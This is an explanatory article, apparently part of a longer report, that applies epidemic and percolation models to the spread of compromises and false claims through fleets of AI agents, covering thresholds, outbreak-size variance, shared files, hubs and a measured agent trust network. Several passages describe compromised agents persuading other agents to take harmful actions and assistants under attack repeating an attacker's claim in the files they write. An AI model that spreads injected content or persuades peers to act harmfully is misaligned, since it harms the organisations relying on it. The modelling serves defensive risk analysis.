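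## How does the assumed network change the estimated size of an outbreak?

A reproduction number above one means that a large outbreak is possible, but it doesn't determine how many agents the outbreak will reach. To estimate that, a modeller needs a contact network and the transmission probability *T*, the chance that an infected agent ever infects a given clean neighbour. Experiments can supply rough values of *T*, but modellers often assume the network, and their choice can change the estimate from a handful of agents to most of the agents that an organisation runs.

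### An outbreak as a connected cluster

*The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) treats outbreak size as a problem in percolation, the study of what stays connected when links disappear at random. The method applies to the SIR model, in which recovered agents are immune, so an infected agent has only one period in which to infect each neighbour. A modeller can keep each link with probability *T* and delete it otherwise, all in advance, instead of simulating the outbreak day by day. The outbreak then consists of the first infected agent and every agent it can reach along the remaining links, a group called a cluster.

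In the office with four team folders, for example, each assistant has four contacts. At *T* = 0.3, the first infected assistant has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of losing all four links, in which case the outbreak ends with that assistant. Otherwise the outbreak reaches every teammate in the same cluster.

Percolation gives the final size of an outbreak but not its speed, because the calculation uses the probability that an agent infects a neighbour, not the time at which it does so. An agent that infects each neighbour at a rate of 0.1 a day for three days has the same transmission probability, 1 − e^(−0.3) or about 26%, as one that infects at 0.3 a day for one day.

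Newman also argued that *T* can vary at random between pairs of agents without changing the result, because only its average matters. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* found that this is only partly true. An agent's transmissions are not independent, because they all depend on how long it stays infected. An agent that is reset within an hour will probably infect nobody, while one that stays infected for a month may infect all of its neighbours. Percolation still gives the correct threshold and the correct final size of a large outbreak, but it can overstate the take-off probability, which is the chance that a large outbreak happens. In a large, fully mixed population with a reproduction number of 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of agents whether or not transmissions are independent. The take-off probability is also about 80% if they are independent, but only 50% if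 agents recover at a constant rate, as in the contact process.

One-way links further separate the chance that an outbreak spreads from the number of agents it reaches. *The structure and function of complex networks* notes that computer viruses usually spread over directed networks, unlike most human diseases. In the office layout with five writers, an outbreak can spread only if it starts with a writer, but it can then reach everyone. For such cases, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) recommends percolation on a network with both one-way and two-way links.

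### From degrees to outbreak size

Suppose a modeller knows how many links each agent has but treats the network as otherwise random. Write E[*k*] for the mean degree and E[*k*²] for the mean of the squared degree. The reproduction number is then

*R* = *T*(E[*k*²] − E[*k*])/E[*k*]

The squared term appears because infections travel along links, and a link is more likely to lead to a well-connected agent. An agent with 44 links is eleven times as likely to be at the end of a random link as an agent with 4. An agent with *k* links can pass the infection along only *k* − 1 of them, since the other leads back to its source. The formula multiplies *T* by the average of *k* − 1, weighted by *k*.

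Final size is easiest to calculate in a purely random network, where every pair of agents has the same chance of a link. Degrees then follow a Poisson distribution, and *R* is simply *T* times the mean degree. Let *S* be the share of agents that a large outbreak reaches. An agent has E[*k*] neighbours on average, a share *S* of them become infected, and each infected neighbour transmits with probability *T*. The agent therefore receives *RS* transmissions on average and escapes all of them with probability e^(−*RS*), so

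*S* = 1 − e^(−*RS*)

At *R* = 1.8, the solution is about 0.73. When *R* is one or less, the only solution is zero, so an outbreak can infect only a negligible share of a large fleet.

Other degree distributions need one more step. Let *x* be the probability that a given link does not infect an agent. An agent with *k* links escapes infection with probability *xᵏ*, so *S* is one minus the average of *xᵏ* over all agents. To find *x*, note that a link fails to infect if it doesn't transmit, or if it would transmit but the neighbour escapes infection through its own other links:

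*x* = 1 − *T* + *T* × (average of *x*^(*k*−1) over neighbours)

This average again weights each agent in proportion to its degree. A computer can solve the equation by starting with a guess for *x* and repeatedly substituting the result back in.

### Three networks with the same number of links

This comparison uses three very large fleets whose agents have 6 contacts on average. In the even network, every agent has exactly 6. In the random network, agents are connected purely at random, so the number of contacts per agent follows a Poisson distribution. In the hub network, 95% of agents have 4 contacts and 5% are hubs with 44, which gives the same average (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 44 = 6).

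The formulas give the following results, where the last four columns show the share of agents that a large outbreak reaches.

| Network | Threshold value of *T* | *R* at *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 0.2 | *T* = 0.25 | *T* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.20 | 0.5 | None possible | None possible | 51% | 75% |
| Purely random | 0.17 | 0.6 | None possible | 31% | 58% | 73% |
| Hubs | 0.06 | 1.8 | 17% | 40% | 51% | 62% |

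At *T* = 0.1, only the hub network can have a large outbreak. In the even network, each newly infected agent has five other neighbours and infects 0.5 of them on average. An outbreak there reaches an average of 2.2 agents, including the first, compared with 2.5 in the purely random network. In the hub network, an infected hub infects 4.3 further agents on average, while an ordinary agent infects 0.3. Hubs are 5% of agents but have 37% of link ends, so about 37% of transmissions reach a hub. Each newly infected agent therefore infects an average of 0.63 × 0.3 + 0.37 × 4.3, or about 1.8, further agents. A large outbreak in this network reaches 79% of the hubs but only 13% of the other agents.

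At *T* = 0.3, the order reverses. The infection can now spread without hubs, so the final size depends mainly on how many agents have few links and so often escape infection. In both the even network and the hub network, each link has about a 20% chance of infecting an agent. An agent with six links therefore has about a 25% chance of escaping (0.8⁶), while an agent with four has about a 40% chance (0.8⁴). Nearly all hubs become infected, but there are too few of them to make up the difference. The purely random network falls in between because about 15% of its agents have three or fewer links.

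A modeller who wrongly assumed an even network would therefore miss the danger from weakly infectious content and overestimate the damage from highly infectious content. No single correction would fix this, because the direction of the error depends on *T*.

The assumed network still changes the estimated size of an outbreak when the reproduction numbers match. If the modeller adjusts *T* so that *R* is 1.8 in all three networks, large outbreaks reach 88% of agents in the even network, 73% in the purely random one and 17% in the hub network. Reporting only a reproduction number therefore does little to narrow this range.

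The comparison also assumes a fixed transmission probability per link. An agent may instead have a limited capacity to transmit, which it divides among its neighbours, as in the contact process that physicists use. Suppose each infected agent passes the infection to 1.8 neighbours on average, whatever its degree. The probability per link is then 0.45 for an ordinary agent in the hub network and 0.04 for a hub. Newman showed that in this case the threshold depends only on the mean degree, and *R* is 1.5 in both the even and the hub network. But a large outbreak reaches 75% of agents in the even network and only 29% in the hub network, because over a third of the link ends belong to hubs, which are now unlikely to transmit the infection through any one link.

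Newman checked the percolation formulas against simulated outbreaks on networks of 100,000 nodes, in which most nodes had few links and a small number had many. For one of these networks, the formula gave a threshold of *T* = 0.329, and the simulations gave about 0.32. A fully mixed model with the same average number of transmissions from each infected node gave 0.558. Anyone using that model would have mistaken dangerous values of *T* between about 0.33 and 0.558 for safe ones.

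### A test with 4,000 simulated agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the Federal Reserve, applied the same theory to fleets of AI agents. They simulated outbreaks on purely random networks of 4,000 agents, with reproduction numbers (*R*) from 0.2 to 2.6. Above the threshold, the simulated final size differed from the solution of *S* = 1 − e^(−*RS*) by half a percentage point on average. At *R* = 2, a large outbreak reached about 80% of the fleet.

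The extended model adds a second network through which an outbreak can spread. In the first network, a compromise passes through technical links such as shared credentials or tools, and each compromised agent infects 0.8 others on average. In the second, a compromised agent persuades others to take the harmful action. If each agent persuades 0.4 others on average, the combined reproduction number is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31% of agents. If each persuades 0.8, the combined number is 1.6 and the outbreak reaches 64%.

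These results depend on what a persuaded agent can do next. Nagaraj and Lee assume that it can spread the problem by both routes. They also consider the case where it can only persuade others, because it has no technical exploit to pass on. In that case, the larger of the two reproduction numbers determines whether a large outbreak is possible, and neither example could produce one.

The simulations are good evidence that the formula works for a few thousand agents, but only if the network is purely random. They can't show whether a real fleet resembles such a network, because they rely on the same assumption as the formula. Nagaraj and Lee also chose their parameter values for illustration rather than estimating them from deployed agents.

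Even with the right type of network, an uncertain reproduction number can make the estimated size very uncertain. In the persuasion example, increasing *R* by a third, from 1.2 to 1.6, doubles the outbreak. Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, studied how errors in the inputs affect the predicted chance of a large outbreak. In a model without an explicit network, the prediction was most sensitive near *R* = 1 if infected individuals each infected fairly similar numbers of others. When a few caused most infections, with a dispersion parameter *k* of 0.3 or less, the prediction was most sensitive at values of *R* above one. Outbreaks in a fleet with strong superspreading could therefore be hard to forecast even when *R* is clearly above one.

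In an office of twenty, the formulas are less useful because large and small outbreaks are hard to tell apart. *Effects of epidemic threshold definition on disease spread statistics* (2008) found that in finite networks the estimated size of an epidemic depends on the minimum size a modeller counts as an epidemic. Niu and colleagues used a minimum of seven agents out of 32. With a minimum of four, they would have counted more outbreaks, with a smaller average size. Two studies of small fleets are comparable only if they use the same minimum or publish every outbreak size.

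### Clusters of colleagues and links between groups

The formulas so far assume that an agent's neighbours are rarely linked to each other. Boudreau and colleagues note that the percolation calculation is exact only on treelike networks, where an agent's neighbours are connected only through that agent. Shared resources instead create many groups of agents that are linked to each other, a pattern called clustering.

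Suppose each agent in a large fleet uses two folders, each folder has four users, and the fleet is otherwise random. Each agent then has six contacts, as in the even network. If each contact still transmits independently with *T* = 0.3, a large outbreak reaches 64% of the fleet, compared with 75% without clustering. The threshold for a large outbreak rises from 0.20 to about 0.24. Clustering reduces the spread because, when an agent infects two others in the same folder, transmission between those two infects no one new.

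If each agent instead uses only one folder with seven users, it again has six contacts, but no outbreak can exceed seven agents. The number of contacts is the same in all three cases, so a survey of contact counts alone would not distinguish them.

Real organisations usually fall between these extremes, with many contacts inside each team, or "community", and fewer between teams. In *Outbreak dynamics and population vulnerability in stochastic epidemic models on networks*, Ueki, Thompson and Banaji (2026) simulated SIR outbreaks in populations made up of linked communities. They set the reproduction number to 2 and measured the mean size of all outbreaks, including those that died out at once. In a large, fully mixed population, this mean is about 40% of the population, because half of the outbreaks die out early and the other half reach about 80%.

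The mean outbreak size in the linked groups was usually smaller than this. An infection could run out of uninfected members in one group before it reached another, or die out by chance before crossing. The reduction was largest when groups were small and poorly connected. The mean rose with the share of infections that crossed between groups, more steeply when groups were large.

The pattern of links affected the size of outbreaks even when the amount of transmission between groups stayed the same. In one set of simulations, Ueki and colleagues arranged the groups in a grid, with each group linked to its four nearest neighbours. They then replaced a small share of the links with random ones, a procedure called small-world rewiring. The number of links didn't change, but the mean outbreak grew because a few long-range links spread the infection to areas where everyone was still uninfected.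 A shared tool that connects two distant departments could have the same effect in a fleet of agents.

Giving each group more neighbours, while keeping total transmission between groups the same, also increased the mean outbreak size. Making some connections much stronger than others reduced it. Ueki and colleagues found effects in the same directions after adjusting the networks so that every group was equally infectious or equally susceptible. They chose the group sizes and connection strengths for illustration, so the direction of each effect is more likely to carry over to AI agents than its magnitude.

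However, when some groups were much more infectious than others, the mean outbreak could be larger than in a fully mixed population with the same reproduction number. This is partly because of how the reproduction number is defined. Ueki and colleagues' main reproduction number is the mean number of infections caused by a first case in a randomly chosen group. In the three-network comparison at *T* = 0.1, a randomly chosen first agent infects 0.6 others in every network, so all three have the same reproduction number by this definition. But in the hub network, agents infected later are more likely to be hubs, and each infects 1.8 others on average. A comparison at "the same reproduction number" therefore needs to specify which definition it uses.

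A small outbreak can also leave much of the network exposed. Ueki and colleagues let outbreaks run to their end, made everyone who had been infected immune, and then introduced the infection again. They counted a population as protected if the expected size of the next outbreak was at most a tenth of its original value. After large outbreaks, the population was protected 50% of the time in one small-world grid, 88% of the time in a network with strong hubs, and only 18% of the time in a network with very uneven connection strengths. In a fleet of agents, a false claim that dies out in one department may leave the others as exposed as before, so the same claim could cause a larger outbreak later.

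### Heavy tails and the vanishing threshold

The hubs in the three-network comparison all have 44 links. In some networks, degrees have no such limit, and the share of nodes with degree *k* falls roughly as *k*^(−α). This distribution, called a power law, has a heavy tail, meaning that very large hubs are rare but not negligible. If α is 3 or less, E[*k*²] grows without limit as the network grows, even if the mean degree stays the same. The reproduction number therefore also grows without limit, and in an infinitely large network any *T* above zero allows a large outbreak.

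*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) also found no epidemic threshold for the SIS model, in simulated networks of up to 8.5 million nodes with a mean degree of 6 and a degree exponent of 3. However, the infected share was very small at low infection rates. It was approximately 2e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the infection rate per link divided by the recovery rate. By this formula, about 7% of nodes are infected at any time when λ = 0.1, and only about 0.25% when λ = 0.05. In a network where every node has six links, the mean-field threshold is one-sixth, so the infection would die out at both rates.

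Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought this explained a puzzle in records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Strains infected only a tiny share of computers, yet they typically survived for 7 to 14 months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. IBM's researchers had attributed the slow spread to local exchange of software, which implies a very different network. The number of infected machines may therefore not be enough to identify which network an infection used.

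The threshold also vanishes only in the limit of ever larger networks. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the usual threshold returns when very high degrees are exponentially rare. For an SIR outbreak on a random network with the degrees from their simulations, the threshold is about *T* = 0.09 if no node has more than 100 links, 0.05 if the limit is 1,000, and 0.02 if it is a million. A company's network of a few thousand agents would still have a threshold, although a lower one than the mean degree suggests.

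Small errors in the exponent α can matter more than the limit on hubs. Newman calculated the SIR threshold for networks whose link counts follow a power law all the way down to nodes with one link. If α is 3 or less, a large outbreak is possible at any *T* above zero. If α is above about 3.48, no large outbreak is possible even when every contact transmits, because almost nine in ten nodes have only one link. The size of *T* matters only between these values. A modeller with records from a few hundred agents could easily misjudge α by 0.5, which is enough to move from one extreme to the other. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* found that for exponents between 2 and 3, the threshold still vanishes whether well-connected nodes tend to link to one another or avoid one another.

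The epidemic threshold also depends on whether agents can be infected again. Mean-field calculations had suggested that the SIS threshold, like the SIR threshold, is above zero when α is greater than 3. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, proved that it is zero for the contact process on large random networks even then. A large enough hub infects many of its neighbours before it recovers, and some of them then reinfect it. The hub and its neighbours can therefore sustain an infection for a very long time and eventually pass it on to other hubs. This cannot happen if recovered nodes are immune, because each hub can then be infected only once.

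The infected share can still be tiny. For an exponent of 4, Chatterjee and Durrett's bounds imply that halving a low infection rate reduces the infected share by a factor of roughly 8 to 32. Their proof also relies on very large hubs. At λ = 0.1, its estimate of how long a single hub sustains the infection applies only to hubs with at least 5,000 neighbours. Few agents exchange messages with that many others, but a tool server or message board could have that many users. The server or board can act as such a hub if its users write the infected content back after someone removes it.

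The number of users each shared resource has can therefore matter as much as the number of contacts each agent has. Newman extended percolation to networks with two kinds of node, using men and women as the example, and the same formula works for agents and resources. In the earlier office example with slow cleaning, each agent used 3 resources, each resource had 20 users, and the reproduction number was about 1.2 if recovered agents were immune. If instead a tenth of the resources had 110 users each and the rest had 10, the average would still be 20, but the reproduction number would rise to 3.9 at the same read and write rates.

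## Why can the same average outbreak hide very different risks?

The two offices of twenty assistants described earlier had the same mean outbreak size, but only one risked losing all twenty at once. Two large fleets can differ in the same way even if their reproduction numbers match, so a modeller also needs the variance of outbreak size to tell them apart.

### Variance below the threshold

The simplest model for this is a branching process, in which each infected agent independently infects a random number of others. The model assumes that uninfected agents never run out, so it suits outbreaks that are small compared with the fleet. Let *R* be the mean number of others that each infected agent infects, and *v* the variance.

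If *R* is below one, every outbreak ends. The first agent infects some others, and each of those starts an outbreak of its own with the same distribution of sizes. The mean size *M* is therefore one, for the first agent, plus *R* outbreaks of mean size *M*:

*M* = 1 + *RM*, so *M* = 1/(1 − *R*)

The variance *V* has two parts. The outbreaks that the newly infected agents start vary in size, which contributes *RV*. The number of those outbreaks also varies, and each extra one adds *M* agents on average, which contributes *vM*². So

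*V* = *RV* + *v*/(1 − *R*)², which gives *V* = *v*/(1 − *R*)³

The mean outbreak size depends only on *R*, but the variance also depends on how unevenly agents infect others. The variance is also much more sensitive to *R*. If *R* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and *v* stays the same, the mean doubles from 5 to 10 and the variance grows eightfold.

### Twenty links or one shared file

Shared resources affect *v* directly. Suppose an infected agent in each of two fleets can reach 20 others. In the first fleet, the agent sends 20 separate messages, and each infects its reader with probability 0.5*w*, independently of the others. In the second, it writes one new file and contaminates it with probability *w*. If the file is contaminated, each of its 20 readers becomes infected with probability 0.5. Either way, the agent infects 10*w* others on average.

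If *w* is 0.08, *R* is 0.8. With separate messages, the variance *v* is 20 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.77. With the file, an agent infects nobody 92% of the time. The other 8% of the time it infects 10 on average, with a variance of 5, so the mean square is 10² + 5 = 105. Over all agents, the mean square is 0.08 × 105 = 8.4, and subtracting 0.8² gives a variance of 7.76.

| At *R* = 0.8 | 20 independent links | One shared file |
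|---|---|---|
| Variance in the number one agent infects | 0.77 | 7.76 |
| Chance that the first agent infects nobody | 44% | 92% |
| Mean outbreak size | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of outbreak size | 10 | 31 |
| Chance of reaching 200 agents or more | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 250 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is measured in agents rather than squared agents. With the file, almost no outbreak is close to the mean size of 5. If the first agent contaminates its file, the outbreak averages 51 agents, made up of the first agent and ten infected readers that each start an outbreak averaging five. Otherwise, only the first agent is infected. *R* is below one in both fleets, but large outbreaks can still happen when agents differ widely in how many others they infect. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* makes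 the same point about disease.

In the fleet with shared files, there is a 43% chance that ten incidents in a row infect no agent beyond the first, compared with about 3 in 10,000 with independent links. An organisation whose agents share files might see such a record and wrongly conclude that nothing spreads between them.

Simulations have a similar problem. A modeller needs about 380 simulated outbreaks to estimate the mean size of 5 agents with a standard error of half an agent if links are independent, and about 3,900 if agents share files.

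The contrast shrinks if agents spread their writing over several files. If the infected agent writes four files with five readers each, and each file independently has a 0.08 probability of being contaminated, *R* is still 0.8 but the standard deviation is about 17. If one decision by the agent determined the content of all four files, the standard deviation would be 31 again.

### Above the threshold

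When *R* is greater than one, some outbreaks keep spreading until they reach much of the fleet, while others die out early. The distribution of outbreak sizes then usually has two peaks, one near zero and one at a much larger size. If outbreaks take off with probability *p* and a large one reaches *L* agents, the variance in size is close to *p*(1 − *p*)*L*². It would be close to zero if every outbreak took off or none did.

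Now let *w* be 0.2, so that *R* is 2 in both fleets. With independent links, each link infects its reader with probability 0.1. Let *s* be the take-off probability. A link fails to start a large outbreak unless it infects its reader and that reader's own outbreak takes off, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.1*s*. The outbreak dies out only if all 20 links fail:

1 − *s* = (1 − 0.1*s*)²⁰

The positive solution is *s* = 0.82. For any *w*, the same argument gives *s* = 1 − (1 − 0.5*ws*)²⁰.

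With the shared file, let *f* be the take-off probability. The agent must contaminate its file, and then at least one of the 20 readers must become infected and start an outbreak that takes off:

*f* = *w*[1 − (1 − 0.5*f*)²⁰]

Substituting *f* = *ws* into this equation and dividing by *w* gives the equation for *s*. The take-off probability with the file is therefore exactly *w* times the probability with independent links, or 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.16.

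We can see why by counting contaminated files instead of infected agents. Each of a contaminated file's 20 readers has a 0.5 chance of becoming infected, and an infected reader then has a chance *w* of contaminating a file of its own. One contaminated file therefore has 20 independent chances of 0.5*w* each to produce another, just as one infected agent has 20 such chances to infect another in the fleet with separate messages. Once a file is contaminated, the outbreak takes off with probability *s*. The first agent contaminates a file only with probability *w*, so an outbreak that starts with that agent takes off with probability *ws*.

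If each of the two fleets has 1,000 agents, and each agent's 20 readers are chosen at random from its fleet, a large outbreak spreads almost as far in one fleet as in the other.

| At *R* = 2, with 1,000 agents | 20 independent links | One shared file |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off probability | 82% | 16% |
| Agents reached by a large outbreak | About 800 | About 800 |
| Mean size of all outbreaks | About 650 | About 130 |
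| Standard deviation | About 310 | About 300 |

Large outbreaks vary in size by only a few tens of agents, so more than 99% of the variance in outbreak size in each fleet comes from whether the outbreak takes off. Above the threshold, the fleets' mean outbreak sizes also differ, by a factor of *w*.

Replacing a shared resource in a model with independent links between its users therefore preserves the reproduction number, the threshold, the size of a large outbreak and, below the threshold, the mean outbreak size. However, it gives the wrong probability of early extinction and the wrong variance. Above the threshold, it also gives the wrong mean and overestimates the probability that an outbreak takes off. Below the threshold, it underestimates the probability of very large outbreaks.

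This matters more when agents write the harmful content down less reliably. In the workplace simulations described earlier, assistants under a strong attack repeated the attack's claim in 69% of their new files. With one file per agent, a *w* of 0.69 would cut the take-off probability by less than a third. An accidental error that agents seldom write down, but that many others read when they do, would behave much more like the example with *w* = 0.2.

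### Uneven spreaders

The shared file produces superspreading among agents that are all alike. In diseases, the usual explanation is that people differ. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, used contact-tracing data from eight diseases to study how much individual infectiousness varies around the mean. They described the number of people that each case infects with a negative binomial distribution, which has a mean *R* and a dispersion parameter *k*. Its variance is

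*v* = *R* + *R*²/*k*

They found that greater variation (a smaller *k*) makes early extinction more likely, and makes large outbreaks rarer but more explosive when they happen.

Differences in *k* can outweigh a large difference in *R*. Boudreau and colleagues list estimates for several diseases. For influenza in Italy in 2009, *R* was about 1.3 and *k* about 8, and a single case had a 37% to 42% chance of starting an epidemic. For the virus that causes COVID-19, in China in 2020, *R* was higher, at about 2.5, but *k* was about 0.1, and a single case had only a 6% to 21% chance. Repeated introductions can still make an epidemic likely, as the pandemic showed. At 14% per case, ten separate introductions have a 78% chance of starting at least one epidemic.

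The same workplace simulations allow a rough calculation for AI agents. Assistants infected early passed the infection to about 1.7 others on average, and about 43% infected none. A negative binomial distribution with those values has a *k* of about 0.7. Under that distribution, a single infected assistant would start a large outbreak about one time in three, compared with 69% of the time under a Poisson distribution with the same mean. The calculation pools runs on four different models and assumes the shape of the distribution, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact figures.

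Even *R* and *v* together don't determine the take-off probability. In the shared-file fleet at *R* = 2, *v* is 17, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.27. A negative binomial distribution with those values gives a take-off probability of 24%, but the correct figure is 16%. The fitted distribution underestimates the chance that an agent infects nobody, which it puts at about 57% when the actual figure is 80%. Anyone fitting *k* to records from agents that share files should check the proportion of agents that infect nobody as well as the variance.

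Miller proved in *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population* that, for a given average transmission probability on a random network, an outbreak is most likely to take off when every infected individual is equally infectious. It is least likely to take off when each infects either all of its contacts or none. With 20 contacts and an average transmission probability of 0.1, the chance of take-off ranges from 8% to 82%, so the shared file's 16% is close to the minimum. A large outbreak reaches the same share of the network regardless of how infectiousness varies. Miller confirmed both results with 10,000 simulated outbreaks per setting on a network of 100,000 nodes.

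Uneven susceptibility has the opposite effect, making large outbreaks smaller without making them less likely. Suppose half of the agents in the fleet with independent links always ignore the harmful content, and the other half are twice as easy to infect as before. *R* is still 2 and the take-off probability is still 82%, but a large outbreak reaches about 40% of the fleet instead of 80%. *Distribution of outbreak sizes for SIR disease in finite populations* (2019) warns that a model which wrongly assumes equal susceptibility may attribute a small final size to low infectiousness. In a fleet that mixes resistant and easily infected models, the next outbreak would then be more likely to take off than estimated from the size of past outbreaks.

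### What outbreak sizes reveal

Below the threshold, the mean outbreak size is 1/(1 − *R*), so *R* can be estimated from a record of outbreak sizes as one minus the reciprocal of their average. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013) showed in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* that the sizes can also be used to estimate *k*, because for a given *R*, uneven transmission produces more isolated cases, more large outbreaks, and fewer outbreaks of intermediate size.

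They tested this on monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, where investigators had both counted the cases in each outbreak and traced who infected whom. Both kinds of data gave an *R* of 0.30, with the same confidence interval. The estimates of *k* were also similar, at 0.36 from outbreak sizes alone and 0.33 from tracing, but the estimate from sizes was much less certain. Its 90% interval ran from 0.16 to 1.47, compared with 0.19 to 0.64 for tracing.

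For agents, outbreak sizes are often easier to obtain than a full record of which agent read what, although an analyst still has to decide which failures belong to the same outbreak. Common-cause failures would distort the estimate, because the analyst could mistake many agents that failed from a shared cause for one large outbreak.

Assuming too little variation also causes false alarms. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated new outbreaks with the same *R* as the monkeypox data and tested whether *R* appeared to have changed. When they estimated *k* from the data, they wrongly found a change at most about 5% of the time. When they assumed a fixed and more even pattern of transmission, the error rate was 10% to 16%. An organisation that assumes its agents spread infections evenly could similarly mistake one large outbreak for a sign that the agents had become easier to infect.

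### Where the outbreak starts

The branching calculations treat the first infected agent as typical, but in a network with hubs it may not be. In the hub network from the earlier comparison, a large outbreak at *T* = 0.1 reaches 79% of hubs and 13% of ordinary agents. These percentages are also the chances that an outbreak starting at each kind of agent becomes large, because an agent is as likely to start a large outbreak as to be caught in one when links run both ways and transmissions are independent. If the first agent is chosen at random, the chance is 17%.

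That average is of little use if outside content usually enters through one known agent. An assistant that reads all incoming mail and writes to everyone is a hub, so the 79% figure applies to it. When the outbreak starts at a random agent, however, whether that agent is a hub explains only about 15% of the variance in whether the outbreak takes off, and chance in the early transmissions accounts for the rest.

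Hubs affect an outbreak differently from agents that are only more infectious. Because hubs have so many contacts, outbreaks tend to reach them early, leaving few to infect later. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* points out that this depletion needn't happen when some individuals are more infectious but no easier to infect, since the outbreak can keep reaching new ones throughout its course. An agent that copies harmful text unusually faithfully would be an example. Two fleets could therefore show equally uneven spread in the first few days and then develop differently.

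### Small fleets and flat distributions

The formulas assume an unlimited supply of clean agents, so they fail near the threshold. At *R* = 0.99, with a variance *v* of 0.99, they give a mean outbreak size of 100 and a standard deviation of about 1,000. Outbreaks in a fleet of 500 agents can't vary that much, because none can reach more than 500 agents.

In small fleets, the risk of a large outbreak also doesn't change suddenly at *R* = 1. In the 32-agent simulations by Niu and colleagues, the share of large outbreaks rose from 4.6% at *R* = 0.64 to 19.6% at *R* = 1.2 and 58.4% at *R* = 2.4. Bringing *R* just below one in a fleet of this size therefore reduces the risk of a large outbreak but does not eliminate it.

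Weak links between groups can remove the gap between small and large outbreaks. Ueki and colleagues simulated 50,000 outbreaks for each version of a grid of 247 groups with 30 members each. With mostly local links, the distribution of outbreak sizes was flatter and included many medium-sized outbreaks. As they replaced local links with random long-range ones, the outbreaks separated more clearly into small and large.

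Their approximation for groups that are all linked to one another shows how a flat distribution can arise. If each infected agent has a small chance *c* of starting an outbreak in a particular other group, then *m* infected agents start one there with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)^*m*. Suppose an office fleet has four teams, an outbreak that takes off in a team infects 40 agents, and *c* is 0.9%. One team's outbreak then has about a 30% chance of starting another in each of the other teams.

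| Chance that one team's outbreak starts another in a given team | One team | Two teams | Three teams | All four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

Each of the last four columns gives the probability that the outbreak reaches the number of teams in its heading. Outbreaks in the top row have no typical size and no natural line between small and large, so the take-off probability is a poor summary. A planner would learn more from the chance of exceeding a size that matters, such as the number of agents technicians can repair in a day.

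### One network or many

A modeller seldom knows the exact network. The usual approach is to choose a type of network, have a computer draw many examples at random, and simulate outbreaks on each. The resulting spread of sizes mixes two things. Outbreaks on the same network differ by chance, and networks of the same type differ from one another. The total variance is the sum of the two:

total variance = average variance within a network + variance of the network means

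Suppose a fleet has two departments of 500 agents each. The modeller thinks there is a 50% chance that the departments share a tool through which any large outbreak would spread from one to the other. Half of all outbreaks become large, reaching 800 agents if the departments share the tool and 400 if they don't. For simplicity, we ignore the small outbreaks.

With the tool, the mean is 400 and the variance is 160,000. Without it, the mean is 200 and the variance is 40,000. The average variance within a network is therefore 100,000. Each mean is 100 away from the overall mean of 300, so the variance between networks is 10,000, only an eleventh of the total variance.

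That eleventh matters more when the organisation wants to forecast the average size of several outbreaks. Suppose it has ten separate outbreaks in a year, with all agents clean and susceptible again before each one. Chance differences between outbreaks partly cancel in the average, so the variance within a network falls to 10,000. The variance between networks stays at 10,000, because all ten outbreaks happen on the same network, which either has the shared tool or doesn't. It now makes up half of the total variance, and the organisation can reduce it by finding out whether the departments share the tool, but not by running more simulations.

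Separating variation between networks from variation within each network requires several runs on each of several networks. Ueki and colleagues drew 100 networks for each setting, simulated 1,000 outbreaks on each and plotted every network's mean separately. Some scatter among these means is sampling error. If the standard deviation within a network is 40% of the population, for example, a mean from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and only scatter well beyond that reflects real differences between networks.

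Niu and colleagues instead ran 500 outbreaks per setting on a single, perfectly regular network. Their results therefore measure chance variation within that network, but not how much the results would change on another network with the same number of links. Running one outbreak on each of 500 random networks would give the total variance, but no way to separate the part due to chance from the part due to differences between networks.

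## Which network should a model of AI agents use?

A modeller has to choose a type of random network before drawing any, but few researchers have measured how real agents are connected. The networks reconstructed from the file-sharing simulations are based on actual reads, but the researchers wrote the schedule that produced those reads. Three studies from 2026 examined agents and tools already in use, but each counted something different, and none recorded which agents read what other agents wrote.

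### Trust links among 626 agents

*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) maps the Pilot Protocol, a network that gives AI agents addresses and private connections. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw. Two agents can communicate only after a handshake creates a trust link between them. Messages are encrypted, so Calin, whose company operates the network, used the registry's list of trust links from 11 February 2026.

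Agents in the registry had about 6.3 links on average, and the best-connected agent had 39. But 401 of the 626 agents had a link to themselves, perhaps because an installation script ran the handshake with every address on a list, including the agent's own. Those links can't carry an infection to other agents. Without them the mean is 5.0, so a modeller who used the registry's figure would overstate the number of contacts by about a quarter.

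The largest connected group contained 412 agents, or 66% of the total. The next largest had 36, and 66 agents had no links. An infection that spread only along trust links could therefore reach at most 412 agents. In a purely random network with the same mean degree, the largest group would contain about 99% of agents, so a modeller who assumed such a network would overestimate the worst case by about 50%.

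The network was also highly clustered. On average, 37% of the possible links between an agent's contacts existed, compared with about 0.8% in a comparable random network. Hubs lower the threshold for a large outbreak, while clustering raises it. Calin's counts imply that an agent at the end of a random link has about 8.4 other contacts, compared with 5.0 in a purely random network. Without clustering, a large outbreak would therefore become possible at a transmission probability of about 0.12 instead of 0.20. But about 38% of those other contacts are also linked to the agent that passed the infection on, which may already have infected them. Excluding them all leaves 5.2 contacts and raises the threshold to about 0.19. This correction is rough, but it suggests that a model with hubs and no clustering could give a less accurate threshold than a model with neither.

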